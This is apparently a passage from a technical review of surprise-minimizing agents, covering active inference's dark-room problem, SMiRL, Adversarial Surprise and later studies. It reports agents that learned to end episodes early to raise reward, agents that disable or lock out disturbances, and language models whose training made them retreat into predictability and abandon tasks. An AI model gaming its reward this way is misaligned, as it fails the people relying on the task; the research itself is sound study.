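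The two-room example suggests where the charge holds. With the food preference fixed beforehand, the model makes a definite prediction that the agent will spend 91 steps in 100 in the dark. An animal that plays outside when it is full refutes that model. A theorist who then adds a preference for play needs independent evidence for it, as there is for body temperature. Perception researchers have such evidence for a few other expectations, such as that light comes from above and that objects move slowly. Nobody has produced it for poetry or mountain walks. The reply therefore works well for bodily needs and some kinds of looking around, but it has almost no content as an account of everything people want.

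### A controller by construction

Whether or not this reply helps the theory of the mind, it implies that an agent with a fixed expectation has to change what it senses, like the fish on dry land. Buckley and colleagues describe such action as control, which reduces the gap between an organism's actual path and the desired one. They note that this assumes the built-in expectations help the organism survive, perhaps because evolution selected them. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and an agent with harmful expectations would work just as hard to fulfil them.

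The example shows how much such an agent can gain from control. If it goes out to eat, it accumulates 129 bits of surprise over a hundred steps. If it could carry enough food into the dark room, it would accumulate 102, so stocking the room is worthwhile if doing so adds less than 27 bits. The result would be something like Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, and an agent with only these preferences would build such a room as well as stay in it.

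Access to the food matters much more than convenience. If someone locked the agent in the dark at the start, its total surprise would rise from 129 bits to 640, so it should be willing to accept up to 511 bits of extra surprise to keep the door open. The agent has no preference about doors, but it seeks control over this one because it prefers being fed and its model predicts that a locked door leads to hunger. With a stronger preference for being fed, it would accept more. If hunger had a probability of 1 in 1,024 instead of 1 in 64, each hungry step would add 10 bits of surprise, and the agent would accept up to about 870 bits to keep the door open.

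How early the agent acts depends on how it regulates itself. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, observes that a system driven only by prediction error has to wait for the error, which is no use when a lion is approaching. He quotes a warning by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that error-controlled regulation is "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and that control in advance evolves to overcome its limits. Friston relies on the same 1970 paper in the dialogue for its theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and the two uses are compatible. A thermostat acts only after the room gets cold, whereas an agent that plans with expected free energy can act on a forecast. In the example, the agent goes out to eat on the eleventh step, before it has ever been hungry. If it can foresee that someone will lock the door, it has a reason to prop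 the door open beforehand.

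## The reinforcement-learning answer: in a disorderly world predictability has to be made

The agent that props the door open does so because someone gave it a preference for being fed. Berseth and colleagues asked what an agent does without such a preference, when it has only a record of what it has seen so far. They first posted their method, SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), in December 2019 and published the final version in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their answer to the dark-room objection is that most worlds are too disorderly to contain a ready-made dark room.

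Berseth (2020) explains the motivation for the method in plain language in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*. Millions of people band together to build cities that supply water, food, gas and electricity, largely to keep heat, cold, wind and storms from disrupting their lives. Video games reward curiosity because little happens in them until the player explores. Outside video games, the weather and other creatures bring plenty of novelty, and it is hard to keep anything the same.

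An unstable environment, in this sense, is one whose disorder grows unless the agent acts against it. In Tetris, for example, pieces of different shapes keep falling, and if the player drops them carelessly they pile up in a heap that looks different every time. The player has to place them well to keep the board low and much the same from one minute to the next. A maze in which nothing moves is stable, because an agent that does nothing there always sees the same thing.

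### How SMiRL works

A SMiRL agent learns over many episodes, and each of them runs as follows.

1. The density model starts empty.
2. The policy picks an action. Its inputs are the current state, the density model's parameters and the number of steps so far.
3. The world moves to a new state s, and the agent receives the reward log p(s), where p is the density model fitted to the states before s.
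4. The program adds s to the record and refits the density model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

Every so often a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The policy therefore carries over from one episode to the next, unlike the density model.

Suppose the state is a screen, and one cell has been lit in nine of the last ten steps. The model gives that cell a 0.9 probability of being lit. If it is lit again, it contributes log 0.9 = −0.105 to the reward, in natural logarithms. If it is dark, it contributes log 0.1 = −2.303. A simple density model treats the cells as independent, so their contributions add up. On a screen of a hundred such cells, the reward is −10.5 when all of them are lit, and each cell that goes dark lowers it by 2.2.

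One more lit step then raises the cell's probability in the model to 10/11, or 0.909, and a dark step lowers it to 9/11, or 0.818. The policy has to see the model's parameters because the same dark cell brings a large penalty in one episode and almost none in another, depending on what came before, and the policy cannot tell these episodes apart from the screen alone. It also needs the step count, which determines how far the next observation will move the model. After a hundred steps, a dark step lowers a probability of 0.9 only to 0.891.

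With these additions, the next reward depends only on what the policy observes and does, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume. They also let the policy plan for changes in its own model. Berseth says the agent can raise its reward by visiting states that are already familiar or by visiting states that will make later ones familiar. He attributes the complex behaviour to the second.

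### Why the reward limits entropy

The reward comes from a bound on how spread out the agent's states are. Write d(s_t) for the true distribution of the state at step t under the current policy, taken over many episodes. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, a later study that Berseth also worked on, restate the bound as

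Σ H(s_t) = −Σ E[log d(s_t)] ≤ −Σ E[log p(s_t)],

where the sums run over the steps of an episode and p is the density model just before step t. The right-hand side is the total surprise, which is the total reward with its sign reversed. The difference between the two sides is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that cost 0.53 bits per toss in the example of the lopsided coin. Since it is never negative, an agent that collects more reward lowers a ceiling on the entropy of its states.

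The upper bound can be much higher than the entropy. Suppose the wall clock starts at noon in every episode. At any given step, its hands are in the same place in every episode, so the entropy at each step is zero. The density model still assigns a low probability to each new position, so an agent that stopped the clock would earn more reward without reducing this entropy. In practice the agent also discounts later rewards, so it minimizes a version of the upper bound that gives the most weight to the near future.

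### A set point made from experience

Nothing in the algorithm specifies a good state. Suppose the agent can now permanently fix the cell that was lit in nine steps of ten, either on or off. If it fixes the cell on, the surprise is 0.105 at the next step and less at each step after that. If it fixes the cell off, the surprise is 2.303 at the next step, then 1.705, then 1.386. It takes until the 24th dark step for the surprise to fall below 0.325, the average per step if the cell kept flickering as before. The agent does better to keep the light on. If the cell had been dark in nine steps of ten, the same arithmetic would favour keeping it off.

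The starting position therefore matters. A simulated robot that begins each episode standing up soon has a density model centred on standing. If its torso has stayed around 1 metre above the ground with a standard deviation of 0.1, a drop to 0.2 metres is eight standard deviations from the mean and adds 32 units of surprise in one step. The robot resists falling because the experimenters started it upright. If it had spent the episode on its back, standing up would have been penalized instead.

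### Building a shelter

Berseth and colleagues illustrate the argument with a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather, which exposes it to unfamiliar sights for a while. How long the shelter takes to make up for this added surprise depends on how much the robot has already seen. Suppose that outdoors the robot meets one of four equally likely kinds of weather, at 2 bits of surprise per step. It can build a shelter in one step, and the view inside never changes. As in the two-room example, it estimates probabilities by counting, here with five possible observations.

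If the robot goes inside after four steps outdoors, its first step inside carries 3.2 bits of surprise and its third carries less than 2. By the sixth, its total surprise is no higher than if it had stayed outside. If it goes in after forty steps, the first step inside carries 5.5 bits, and it takes about forty steps inside to break even. After long enough in the rain, shelter is more surprising to the robot than rain, so it should stay outside if the episode ends soon.

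The shelter is an illustration and was not one of the main experiments. The closest experiment was the haunted house, a maze in which enemies chase the agent. The agent starts on the left and can escape to a safe room on the right that the enemies can't enter. The route passes through doors whose positions change from episode to episode, so it is more surprising at first than staying put. The trained agent took the route despite the early surprise and reached the room.

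The agent needed help to find the safe room behind several doors, so Berseth and colleagues added a count-based exploration bonus, an extra reward for states the agent has seldom visited. Training can only reinforce what the agent happens to try, and an agent that avoids unfamiliar places is unlikely to stumble on such a room. The experiment supports the claim that a surprise-minimizing policy can prefer a delayed refuge, but it is weak evidence that an agent would find one through surprise minimization alone.

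### Learning from images

Treating every cell of a screen as independent works for a Tetris board. Camera-like images are harder, because single pixels carry little information about what is in the picture. For these, Berseth and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers, the code, by trying to rebuild the image from it. The density model is a bell curve for each number in the code, fitted to the current episode, and the policy sees the means and variances of those curves.

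One episode holds too little data to train an autoencoder, so the autoencoder keeps learning across episodes, while the bell curves restart with each one. As the autoencoder learns, its code for a given image changes, so the reward for that image also changes. In theory this could keep the policy from converging. In the robot tasks, the version with the autoencoder usually did better than the version without it.

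### Tetris

For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues compared the SMiRL agent with two curious agents and an "oracle" trained on the game's own reward. One curious agent used ICM, which rewards errors in predicting what an action will do. The other used random network distillation (RND), which rewards states that a neural network has not yet learned to recognize. Berseth reports that after 2,000 rounds of training the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, as well as the oracle, and did not lose a game. The ICM agent built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and its scores fell as training went on.

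The reward favors clearing rows. Suppose a cell near the top has been empty in all of the last fifty steps. Counting as before, the model gives it a probability of 1/52 of being filled, so filling it lowers the reward by 3.95, while leaving it empty lowers it by 0.02. A cell near the bottom that is filled half the time lowers the reward by 0.69 either way. Blocks in the lower rows therefore reduce the reward less than blocks in the upper rows, and the only way to keep placing pieces without raising the stack is to complete rows. Berseth shows the density model during a game, and its predicted blocks become increasingly confined to the bottom row as the episode goes on.

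Hugessen and colleagues repeated the Tetris result in 2024 with five training runs, each started from a different random seed. Their surprise-minimizing agent consistently survived to the 200-step limit of an episode, so the effect did not depend on a lucky run. They also found surprise a better learning signal than the task reward. They call that reward "row-clearing", but their appendix defines it as −100 on a losing step and zero on every other step. An agent learns slowly from a reward that arrives only at defeat, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. The study is also not an independent replication, since Berseth took part in both studies and the second used the first one's version of the game.

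### Ending the game early

An appendix to the SMiRL paper reports that some agents at first learned to end their episodes early. In Tetris, the reward at each step is the logarithm of the state's probability, which is never positive because a probability can't exceed 1. If a typical step brings a penalty of 3, the penalties add up to 30 over ten steps and 600 over 200 steps, so the agent that loses quickest has the highest total reward. The curious agent in Breakout, which had the opposite reward, learned to stay alive.

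Berseth and colleagues used two methods to stop agents from avoiding surprise by ending the episode early. One was "god mode", in which the player cannot die. The other was the soft reset, in which the game restarts after a loss but the episode continues, so the agent keeps accumulating surprise. Hugessen and colleagues subtracted a running average from the reward, so that an ordinary step earns about zero, which removes most of the incentive to end early.

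These agents therefore survive partly because of how their designers set them up. Minimizing surprise leads an agent to keep itself going only where stopping does not also stop the penalties. With bell-curve models, though, the penalty can become a reward, because the density of a narrow bell curve can exceed 1, which makes its logarithm positive, and a very steady agent would then gain from every further step. Free-energy theorists don't meet this problem in the same form, because in their theory a living thing's model makes its own death improbable. SMiRL has no such expectation unless someone adds it.

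### Monsters and robots

The other main tests used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, and a simulated two-legged robot.

In the VizDoom task TakeCover, monsters throw fireballs, more of them appear as time passes, and the agent can only move. The SMiRL agent, evaluated by how much damage it took, learned to dodge. A fireball that hits fills the view with an explosion, an unusual sight, so an agent that avoids explosions also avoids damage. In DefendTheLine, monsters attack the agent's position and it can shoot back. Berseth and colleagues report that it learned to shoot enemies, among other behaviours.

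In one task the robot started out sliding towards a cliff, and learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. In another it stood on a small treadmill moving backwards, and learned to jump forward to stay on longer. In the third it stood on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and objects flew at it. Success in all three meant not falling, and the surprise-minimizing robots fell less often. The robots that followed ICM jumped off the cliff and rolled about on the treadmill, which Berseth describes as maximizing "the variety (and quantity) of falls".

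He also reports that SMiRL performed better on the treadmill with ICM added than on its own. The two rewards do not cancel out, because ICM rewards novelty in the effects of actions, while SMiRL rewards familiarity in the states the agent reaches. A robot can earn ICM's reward by trying unfamiliar leg movements while its body stays upright in a familiar state.

The learned behaviours fall into three of the four ways to lower surprise.

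| World | What disturbs the agent | What the agent learned | Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Randomly chosen pieces | Clears rows and keeps the board low | Stabilizing |
| Cliff | Its own slide towards the edge | Braces against the ground | Stabilizing |
| Treadmill | The moving belt | Jumps forward | Stabilizing |
| Pedestal | Pushes and thrown objects | Keeps its balance | Stabilizing |
| TakeCover | Fireballs | Dodges | Hiding |
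| DefendTheLine | Monsters | Shoots them | Disabling |
| Haunted house | Pursuing enemies | Goes to the safe room | Hiding |
| Assault (Atari) | Attackers | Hides | Hiding |
| Carnival (Atari) | Moving objects on the screen | Thins them out | Disabling |

Dodging is the hardest behaviour to classify. The agent moves out of each fireball's path but doesn't change the monsters, so dodging counts as hiding, even though the agent has to keep doing it. Blocking is the one behaviour that none of the agents learned, so the experiments include no example of the shelter most people remember from this work. This may be because none of these worlds gave the agent anything to build with.

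The table also shows that these agents' choice between hiding, stabilizing and disabling came from the environment and controls that the experimenters supplied. The agent in TakeCover had no weapon and the robot had only its own body, while the agent in DefendTheLine had a gun and used it. The reward does not distinguish a monster that has stopped moving because it is dead from one that has gone away.

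Hugessen and colleagues added a clear example of disabling. In their Butterflies world, an agent can catch butterflies that flutter at random over a grid. The surprise-minimizing agent learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly can't add new patterns to the grid. An agent rewarded for surprise learned to leave them alone. The result is clearer on the 32-by-32 grid than on the 10-by-10 grid, where even an agent moving at random catches most of the butterflies.

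### Adding surprise to a task

A designer can also use SMiRL alongside an ordinary reward. The combined reward is

r = r_task + α r_SMiRL,

where α sets the weight of predictability. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for walking forward, and walking, while it is still unfamiliar, costs 4 units more surprise per step than standing. At α = 0.12 the extra surprise costs 0.48 points and the robot walks. At α = 0.3 it costs 1.2 points and the robot stands still. With a small weight the surprise term mostly discourages falls and wild movement. The same formula, with α at about 0.12, made energy use steadier in the simulations of *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021).

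Berseth and colleagues added the surprise term to a task reward in DefendTheLine, where the agent was rewarded for staying alive, and in training a robot to walk. The term sped up learning in both, and did so more than novelty bonuses did. This fits the idea behind the method, since a robot falls constantly early in training and gains little from more variety.

The researchers also used demonstrations for the walking robot. The project's website, *Surprise Minimization in Reinforcement Learning*, shows one robot that learned from a reward for moving forward and another that also received the SMiRL reward computed on demonstrations. With demonstrations, the density model starts with states that the designer chose, so those states count as familiar from the first step. On Tetris, the researchers used the same method to make the agent imitate a given picture, such as a checkerboard or a block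 in the lower left corner.

Filling the model in advance gives the agent a set point, much like the prior preference of active inference. That preference stays fixed, but the set point fades as the agent gathers experience, unless the designer gives it a very large weight or stops refitting the model. If the designer starts the model with fifty copies of a pattern and refits it as usual, the agent's own experience counts for as much as the pattern after fifty steps and three times as much after 150.

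### Did the worlds suit the method?

Berseth and colleagues deliberately tested SMiRL in unstable environments, which invites the objection that minimizing surprise was bound to work there. Most standard tests in reinforcement learning are stable, in that nothing unexpected happens unless the agent carries out a deliberate sequence of actions. In these tests a surprise-minimizing agent can minimize surprise by doing nothing, whereas a curious agent has to act skilfully to find novelty. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on Atari games of that kind. Later tests bear them out: Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimizing agent simply stood in place in a still maze, and the language-model agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) retreated into predictability when their training rewarded correct predictions.

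Berseth and colleagues measured instability by comparing the entropy of the states visited by a SMiRL agent, an RND agent and a random policy in each world, including several Atari games. If SMiRL's entropy is far below the random policy's, the world has disorder that an agent can remove. If RND's is far above it, the world stays orderly until an agent disturbs it. On their website, the RND agents' Atari play often has higher entropy than the SMiRL agents'.

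In TakeCover, the RND agent's raw entropy is 1.2 higher than the random policy's, but the published comparison gives the gap as −1.2. A positive gap means that an agent could make the game more chaotic than random actions did, even with the fireballs, whereas a negative gap would mean that seeking novelty led to more orderly states than acting at random.

Hugessen and colleagues turned the same idea into a formula. For an agent whose states have entropy H, in a world where a random agent's states have entropy H_rand, they compute

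f = |H − H_rand| / H_rand.

If the random agent has an entropy of 20, a surprise-minimizing agent that reaches 12 scores 0.4 and a surprise-seeking agent that reaches 26 scores 0.3, so in this world the agent has more influence when it creates order. They argue that a random agent cannot respond to anything, so a large difference from it in either direction is a sign of control. Their combined agent tries both rewards, one per episode, and comes to favour the one with the higher score. It minimized surprise in Tetris and in the large Butterflies world, and sought it in the maze.

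This partly answers the objection, but the argument is still circular. If a world counts as unstable because a SMiRL agent lowers its entropy there, then SMiRL lowers entropy in unstable worlds by definition. The substantive claim is that lowering entropy produces useful behaviour, such as surviving at Tetris. This could have turned out to be false.

Surprise minimization failed in some games. Hugessen and colleagues ran their agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not chosen with entropy in mind. Their combined agent did about as well in Freeway and Breakout as an agent trained on the score. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent that played for points and one that played at random had similar entropy, so controlling entropy could not teach an agent to play well. On the full Atari version of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the agent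 that only minimized surprise scored zero. The original results hold in worlds where disorder and failure go together, as they do in Tetris and on the edge of a cliff, and a designer has to know beforehand that the agent's world is one of these.

Recent work takes it as settled that the environment determines whether an agent should seek or avoid surprise, and tries to remove the need to know which in advance. Hugessen and colleagues describe two earlier methods that alternate between the two: the pair of opposed policies that Fickinger and colleagues trained, and a 2022 method by Andrew Zhao and colleagues in which one agent learns a set of skills of each kind. Both switch after fixed periods, regardless of the environment. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) reuses the Butterflies and maze grids as a pair of tests,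 and aims for a single objective that succeeds on both with the same settings, without an operator choosing the direction.

### Short episodes and the choice of representation

Berseth and colleagues name two limits of their work. The first is that they tested SMiRL only in short episodes, each with a fresh density model. Over a long life the model would become rigid. After ten steps one new observation moves the estimate by as much as a tenth, but after a million steps it hardly moves it at all, so the agent would go on preferring whatever it had seen early on. New arrangements would also be slow to become familiar, as they were for the robot that had stood in the rain for forty steps. A model that forgot old observations would avoid this, but the agent could then get used to anything that changed slowly enough. The agent of Hugessen and colleagues has the same restriction, since it can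 change direction only between episodes, and they leave continual learning to later work.

The second limit is that surprise depends on how the program represents the state. Suppose a screen of forty cells shows one of two pictures at random, each equally often, and the second picture is the first with every cell reversed. A density model that treats cells separately finds each one lit half the time, so it gives every screen a reward of 40 × log 0.5 = −27.7, the worst possible average. A model of whole pictures would give −0.69. The first model therefore gives the agent a strong reason to break whatever switches the pictures, while the second gives it very little.

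## How much disorder the world supplies, and whether hiding is cheaper than control

Agents trained with the same reward for minimizing surprise have learned to shoot monsters, catch butterflies, run for a safe room, or stand still. Which behavior an agent learns depends largely on which one makes its experience predictable soonest, and on whether its experience then stays predictable. Adding a shutter to the two-room example shows how small the difference between the options can be.

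### A shutter in the lit room

Suppose the lit room's pictures appear in a window, and the agent can close a shutter over it in four steps. After that, it sees the same wooden boards at every step, so nothing surprises it. The dark room is ten steps away, along a passage that shows the same eight pictures, so each step there brings 3 bits of surprise, as in the lit room. Over 100 steps, the agent accumulates 300 bits of surprise if it does nothing, 30 if it walks to the dark room, and 12 if it closes the shutter.

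The agent therefore does best to block the pictures, but only because closing the shutter takes six fewer steps than reaching the dark room. If the dark room were two steps away, the walk would add 6 bits of surprise and the agent would hide. It would also hide if the shutter took fifteen steps to close, because closing it would then add 45 bits.

The horizon, or number of steps the agent looks ahead, matters too. The table gives total surprise in bits for the original distances.

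| Horizon | Do nothing | Walk to the dark room (10 steps) | Close the shutter (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 steps | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 100 steps | 300 | 30 | 12 |
| 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 30 | 12 |

With a horizon of three steps, neither plan would help in time, so the agent has no reason to act. At eight steps only the shutter helps. Beyond ten steps both plans help, and the gap between them stays at 18 bits. Steep discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the shutter saves 0.38 bits in total and the walk saves 0.006, which is too little to affect training.

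These totals hold only if both places stay quiet. Suppose the wind keeps blowing the shutter open, and the agent spends four steps in every 25 closing it again. The agent then accumulates 48 bits of surprise over 100 steps, compared with 30 in the dark room, and would prefer the shutter only with a horizon of less than 52 steps. Now suppose the shutter stays closed, and the dark room is only two steps away but creaks a little, at 0.2 bits per step. Hiding is then better for horizons up to 32 steps, and the shutter is better for longer ones. A longer horizon favours whichever place stays quieter, so it doesn't push an agent towards control in general.

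Whether the agent acts depends on how much disorder the room contains and how long the agent's horizon is. Suppose working the shutter is unfamiliar and adds 6 bits of surprise per step, or 24 in total. With the usual pictures, the agent still closes the shutter. If the pictures rarely changed and carried only 0.2 bits per step, doing nothing for 100 steps would add 20 bits, so the agent would leave the shutter open. With a horizon of 200 steps, doing nothing would add 40 bits, so the agent would close it.

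Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that a designer often can't know how much disorder the environment will supply before choosing between a reward for surprise and a reward for predictability, and that the amount may change over time. Their example is a robot butler that does the same chores every day until it has to put out a fire.

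### Butterflies and mazes

Hugessen and colleagues paired the disorderly Butterflies world with a still one, Maze, where only the agent moves. Each world comes in two sizes, 10 by 10 and 32 by 32 cells, and the researchers trained every agent five times. The surprise minimizer caught butterflies in the first world but stood in place in the maze, where its own movement was the only disorder it could remove. The surprise maximizer reached the maze's goal.

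The minimizer cannot hide from the butterflies because it sees a map of the whole grid, so a butterfly in the far corner adds as much disorder as one in the next cell. Its density model treats each cell separately. Under that model, a butterfly that wandered evenly over the grid would add about 8.1 bits of entropy on the small grid and about 11.4 on the large one. The minimizer can remove this entropy only by disabling the butterfly by catching it.

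The adaptive agent in the same study has to discover which world it is in. Hugessen and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. One machine stands for an episode of minimizing surprise and the other for an episode of maximizing it. The payout is the score f, the relative difference from a random agent's entropy, so a change in either direction pays. Before training, the program lets a random agent play for a while to measure its entropy. It then starts each episode by choosing the direction with the higher value of

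average f + √(log t / N),

where t is the number of episodes so far and N is the number spent on that direction. The second term is a bonus for directions the agent has tried less often. Suppose that after 100 episodes the agent has minimized 80 times, with an average f of 0.4, and maximized 20 times, with an average of 0.3. The values are 0.64 and 0.78, so it maximizes next. As the bonuses shrink, the direction with the higher average gets most of the episodes.

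On the large Butterflies grid, this agent settled on minimizing surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On the small grid, it settled on maximizing surprise and left them alone. A random walker catches most of the butterflies on the small grid, so catching them all changes the entropy no more than avoiding them does.

Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies on the large grid. When butterflies were very sparse, the random agent caught hardly any, and the adaptive agent learned to catch almost all of them. At low and medium densities, the adaptive agent kept switching between minimizing and maximizing surprise, which both changed the entropy by about the same amount. At high densities, the random agent caught many butterflies, and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them.

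On a crowded grid, the adaptive agent uses its control to keep the disorder going. Adding butterflies reversed its behaviour because it changed what an agent achieves by wandering about, even though the agent could still catch each butterfly in the same way.

### Two policies in one body

An agent can hide when it sees only part of the world. Fickinger and colleagues tested this in grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and others with lights that changed colour at random. The agent saw only the five-by-five patch of cells around it. A plain SMiRL agent could stay in the empty rooms or turn to face a wall, which fills its view with something that never changes while the lights keep flashing behind the agent.

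The Adversarial Surprise method trains two competing policies in one agent. The Control policy earns the SMiRL reward on its observations. The Explore policy earns the negative of Control's total reward, which Explore receives on the last step of its own turn. Explore therefore tries to leave the agent where Control will struggle to find predictable observations. In the rooms test, the pair visited all four rooms over the course of training, and more rooms per episode than SMiRL or the novelty-seeking agents.

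One of their experiments follows the learning step by step. A noisy room and a dark room are connected by a door whose position changes each episode. The agent starts in the noisy room with the door open. The Control policy moves it for 32 steps, then the Explore policy for 32, then Control for 32 more. Only the second half of each Control turn counts towards the reward, so Control can take surprising actions at first if they lead to less surprise later.

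Early in training the agent wandered at random. Control then learned to find the door and go into the dark room, which plain SMiRL can also learn. Explore responded by walking back into the noisy room, to the point farthest from the door, so that Control could not return before its surprise began to count. Finally, Control learned to lock the door during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get out. The training curves show two fairly sudden changes, one for each new skill.

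A made-up example shows why Control benefits from locking the door. Suppose the farthest point in the noisy room is 22 steps from the dark room, and the noise carries 3 bits per step. On its second turn, Control walks the 22 steps back. The first sixteen don't count, so it accumulates 18 bits. If Control can lock the door in five steps during the first half of its first turn, locking adds nothing to its total and avoids all 18 bits. Without Explore, nothing would take the agent out of the dark room, so it would have no use for the lock. Control switched from hiding to blocking because it could no longer rely on staying in the quiet, as in the example of the shutter in the wind.

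In a similar world, the agent could press a switch that stopped the lights. SMiRL learned to press it, about as often as Adversarial Surprise did, so surprise minimization alone can also lead an agent to disable a source of noise when it has a way to do so. Adversarial Surprise pressed the switch more often than SMiRL when Fickinger and colleagues reset the density model after every pair of turns instead of after every episode. They suggest that this removed the reward for returning to familiar places, so the agent had more to gain from stopping the noise immediately. Neither the novelty seeker RND nor Asymmetric Self-Play, in which one policy sets challenges for another, learned to press the switch.

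Fickinger and colleagues also prove that the game makes the agent explore, provided that dark rooms are common enough. Let d(s, s′) be the number of steps in which the agent can get from state s to state s′ with certainty, or back again, whichever is larger. They assume that no two states ever produce the same observation and that for every state there is a dark room s′ with d(s, s′) = T, where T is the length of Control's turn. Then, if both policies play perfectly, for every state s there is a state s′ that the agent visits with

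d(s, s′) ≤ T.

The agent therefore gets within T steps of everywhere, though it need not visit every state. In the proof, Control can always finish its turn in a dark room, wherever Explore has left the agent. All dark rooms are equally noisy by definition, so Explore can raise the entropy only by varying which one Control ends up in. With four silent dark rooms, always ending in the same one gives 0 bits, and ending in all four equally often gives 2 bits. Explore therefore spreads the visits out, and since every part of the world has a dark room nearby, the agent gets close to all of it.

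An agent that only seeks varied observations has no such incentive. It does best by dividing its time among the rooms in proportion to 2^H, where H is the room's entropy in bits. In the two-room example, it spends eight steps in the lit room for every step in the dark one. With 10 bits of noise in the lit room, it would spend 1,024 steps there for every step in the dark one.

Many unstable worlds fall outside the theorem. In Tetris, the pieces arrive at random, so a player can almost never reach a chosen position with certainty, and the distances used in the proof are undefined. The theorem applies to worlds where the disorder is in what the agent sees in certain places, and where the agent can always reach a hiding place within one turn.

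### Opposite results in one game

Two groups tested the surprise minimizer SMiRL in the same Atari game and got different results, which suggests that the environment alone doesn't determine what such an agent does. In the game, Freeway, a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL scored higher than the four other methods they tested, including their own. Hugessen and colleagues found that it scored zero, while their surprise maximizer and adaptive agent both learned to cross.

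| | Fickinger and colleagues | Hugessen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise minimizer's result | Best of five methods | Zero |
| Density model | One bell curve per pixel | One bell curve per pixel |
| Image size | 20 × 20 | Standard Atari size, 84 × 84 |
| Learning algorithm | PPO, which adjusts the policy directly | DQN, which learns the value of each action |
| Runs compared | Best three of six | All five |

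The score of zero in Freeway is easier to explain. The cars keep coming no matter what the chicken does, so the agent can only reduce disorder by keeping the chicken still, and the pavement becomes its dark room. Fickinger and colleagues explain their result by linking low entropy in Freeway to staying alive and not being hit. But a chicken that never leaves the pavement also avoids being hit, and it scores zero.

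Both groups used bell curves, so the kind of density model can't be the cause, but the image size might be. Suppose a pixel of empty road has hardly changed, and its bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.05. In a sharp image, the chicken might change its brightness by 0.5, or ten standard deviations, which adds 50 units of surprise. In a coarse image, where the chicken blurs into the road, the change might be 0.1, which adds 2 units. Crossing would then be much less surprising in the first study than in the second, and an agent in the first study might get almost the same reward for crossing as for standing still.

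In that case, training could settle on either behaviour by chance. A chicken that only walks forward gets across often, so some runs would score well and others zero, and a comparison of the best three out of six would select the ones that crossed. (The same paper elsewhere gives the number of runs as five.) The experiments also restarted the density model whenever the agent lost a life, but a car in Freeway only knocks the chicken back, so that rule probably made no difference.

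This explanation is a guess that fits the two setups, and neither study tests it. Berseth worked on both, but the later paper does not discuss the disagreement. Running both image sizes with the same learning algorithm and reporting every run could settle the question. Until then, Freeway is poor evidence for either view, and it suggests that results from a handful of games may depend on settings unrelated to how disorderly the world is.

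### Hiding that comes from the training method

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a study of language models, shows more directly that training settings can produce hiding. Yu Wang trained models of three sizes to do household tasks in a text-based simulator. At each step, the model predicted features of its next observation, such as where it would be and which objects it would see. It earned a reward when its predictions were more accurate than at the previous step. These rewards totaled at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task.

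The prediction reward still dominated training. At all three sizes, the trained models predicted perfectly but ran out the 50-step limit and completed no tasks. Wang traces this to how the training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn prediction rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. These become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards a tenth of the size would give the same four numbers, so making the prediction reward smaller doesn't help.

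When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns from predictability alone, at full strength. It drifts towards familiar situations and fails more often, which produces more groups in which every attempt fails. When Wang removed the division and kept everything else, the models completed 51.6% of tasks, about the same as the 52.6% they completed without any prediction reward. Removing the division after a model had collapsed did not reverse the collapse.

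Unlike SMiRL agents, these models had a task reward and an intrinsic reward that depended on their own predictions instead of a density model. A single researcher ran the experiments, and some comparisons rest on one run. But in the main comparison, the simulator and the prediction reward stayed the same, and one step in the training algorithm determined whether the model retreated or worked.

### Agents that need no choice of direction

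Zhao and colleagues train a policy on a mixture of two rewards, one for surprise and one for avoiding it. Along with the state, the policy receives a skill, which is a list of numbers that makes it behave in a particular way. It is rewarded for surprise when the numbers are between 0 and 1, and for avoiding surprise when they are between −1 and 0. The agent uses surprise-seeking skills in the first half of every episode and surprise-avoiding skills in the second.

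After this pretraining, the agent gets a task reward and a short period to adapt. On twelve simulated robot tasks, with twelve runs each, the mixture's typical score was 6% higher than that of the best rival, which only sought surprise. In two Doom scenarios, the mixture beat a version that only avoided surprise, by 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine and by 63,497 to 51,793 in TakeCover. When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to about 30% of a simulated walking robot's actions, the surprise seeker's scores fell but the mixture's hardly changed. All these scores come after training on a task, so they are evidence that practice in both seeking and avoiding surprise is good preparation, but they don't show whether the agent would hide or take control when left to itself.

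In July 2026, Alireza Furutanpey and Schahram Dustdar set out a single reward that does without the switching, in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. The quantity that their agent, PRIME, aims to maximize is

U = I − λH,

where I is how much the agent expects to learn about the way the world works from its next state, and H is the randomness in that state that no amount of learning could remove. Together I and H make up the agent's expected surprise. The reward therefore favours surprise that the agent can learn to predict and penalizes the rest, with a weight λ that they set to 0.5.

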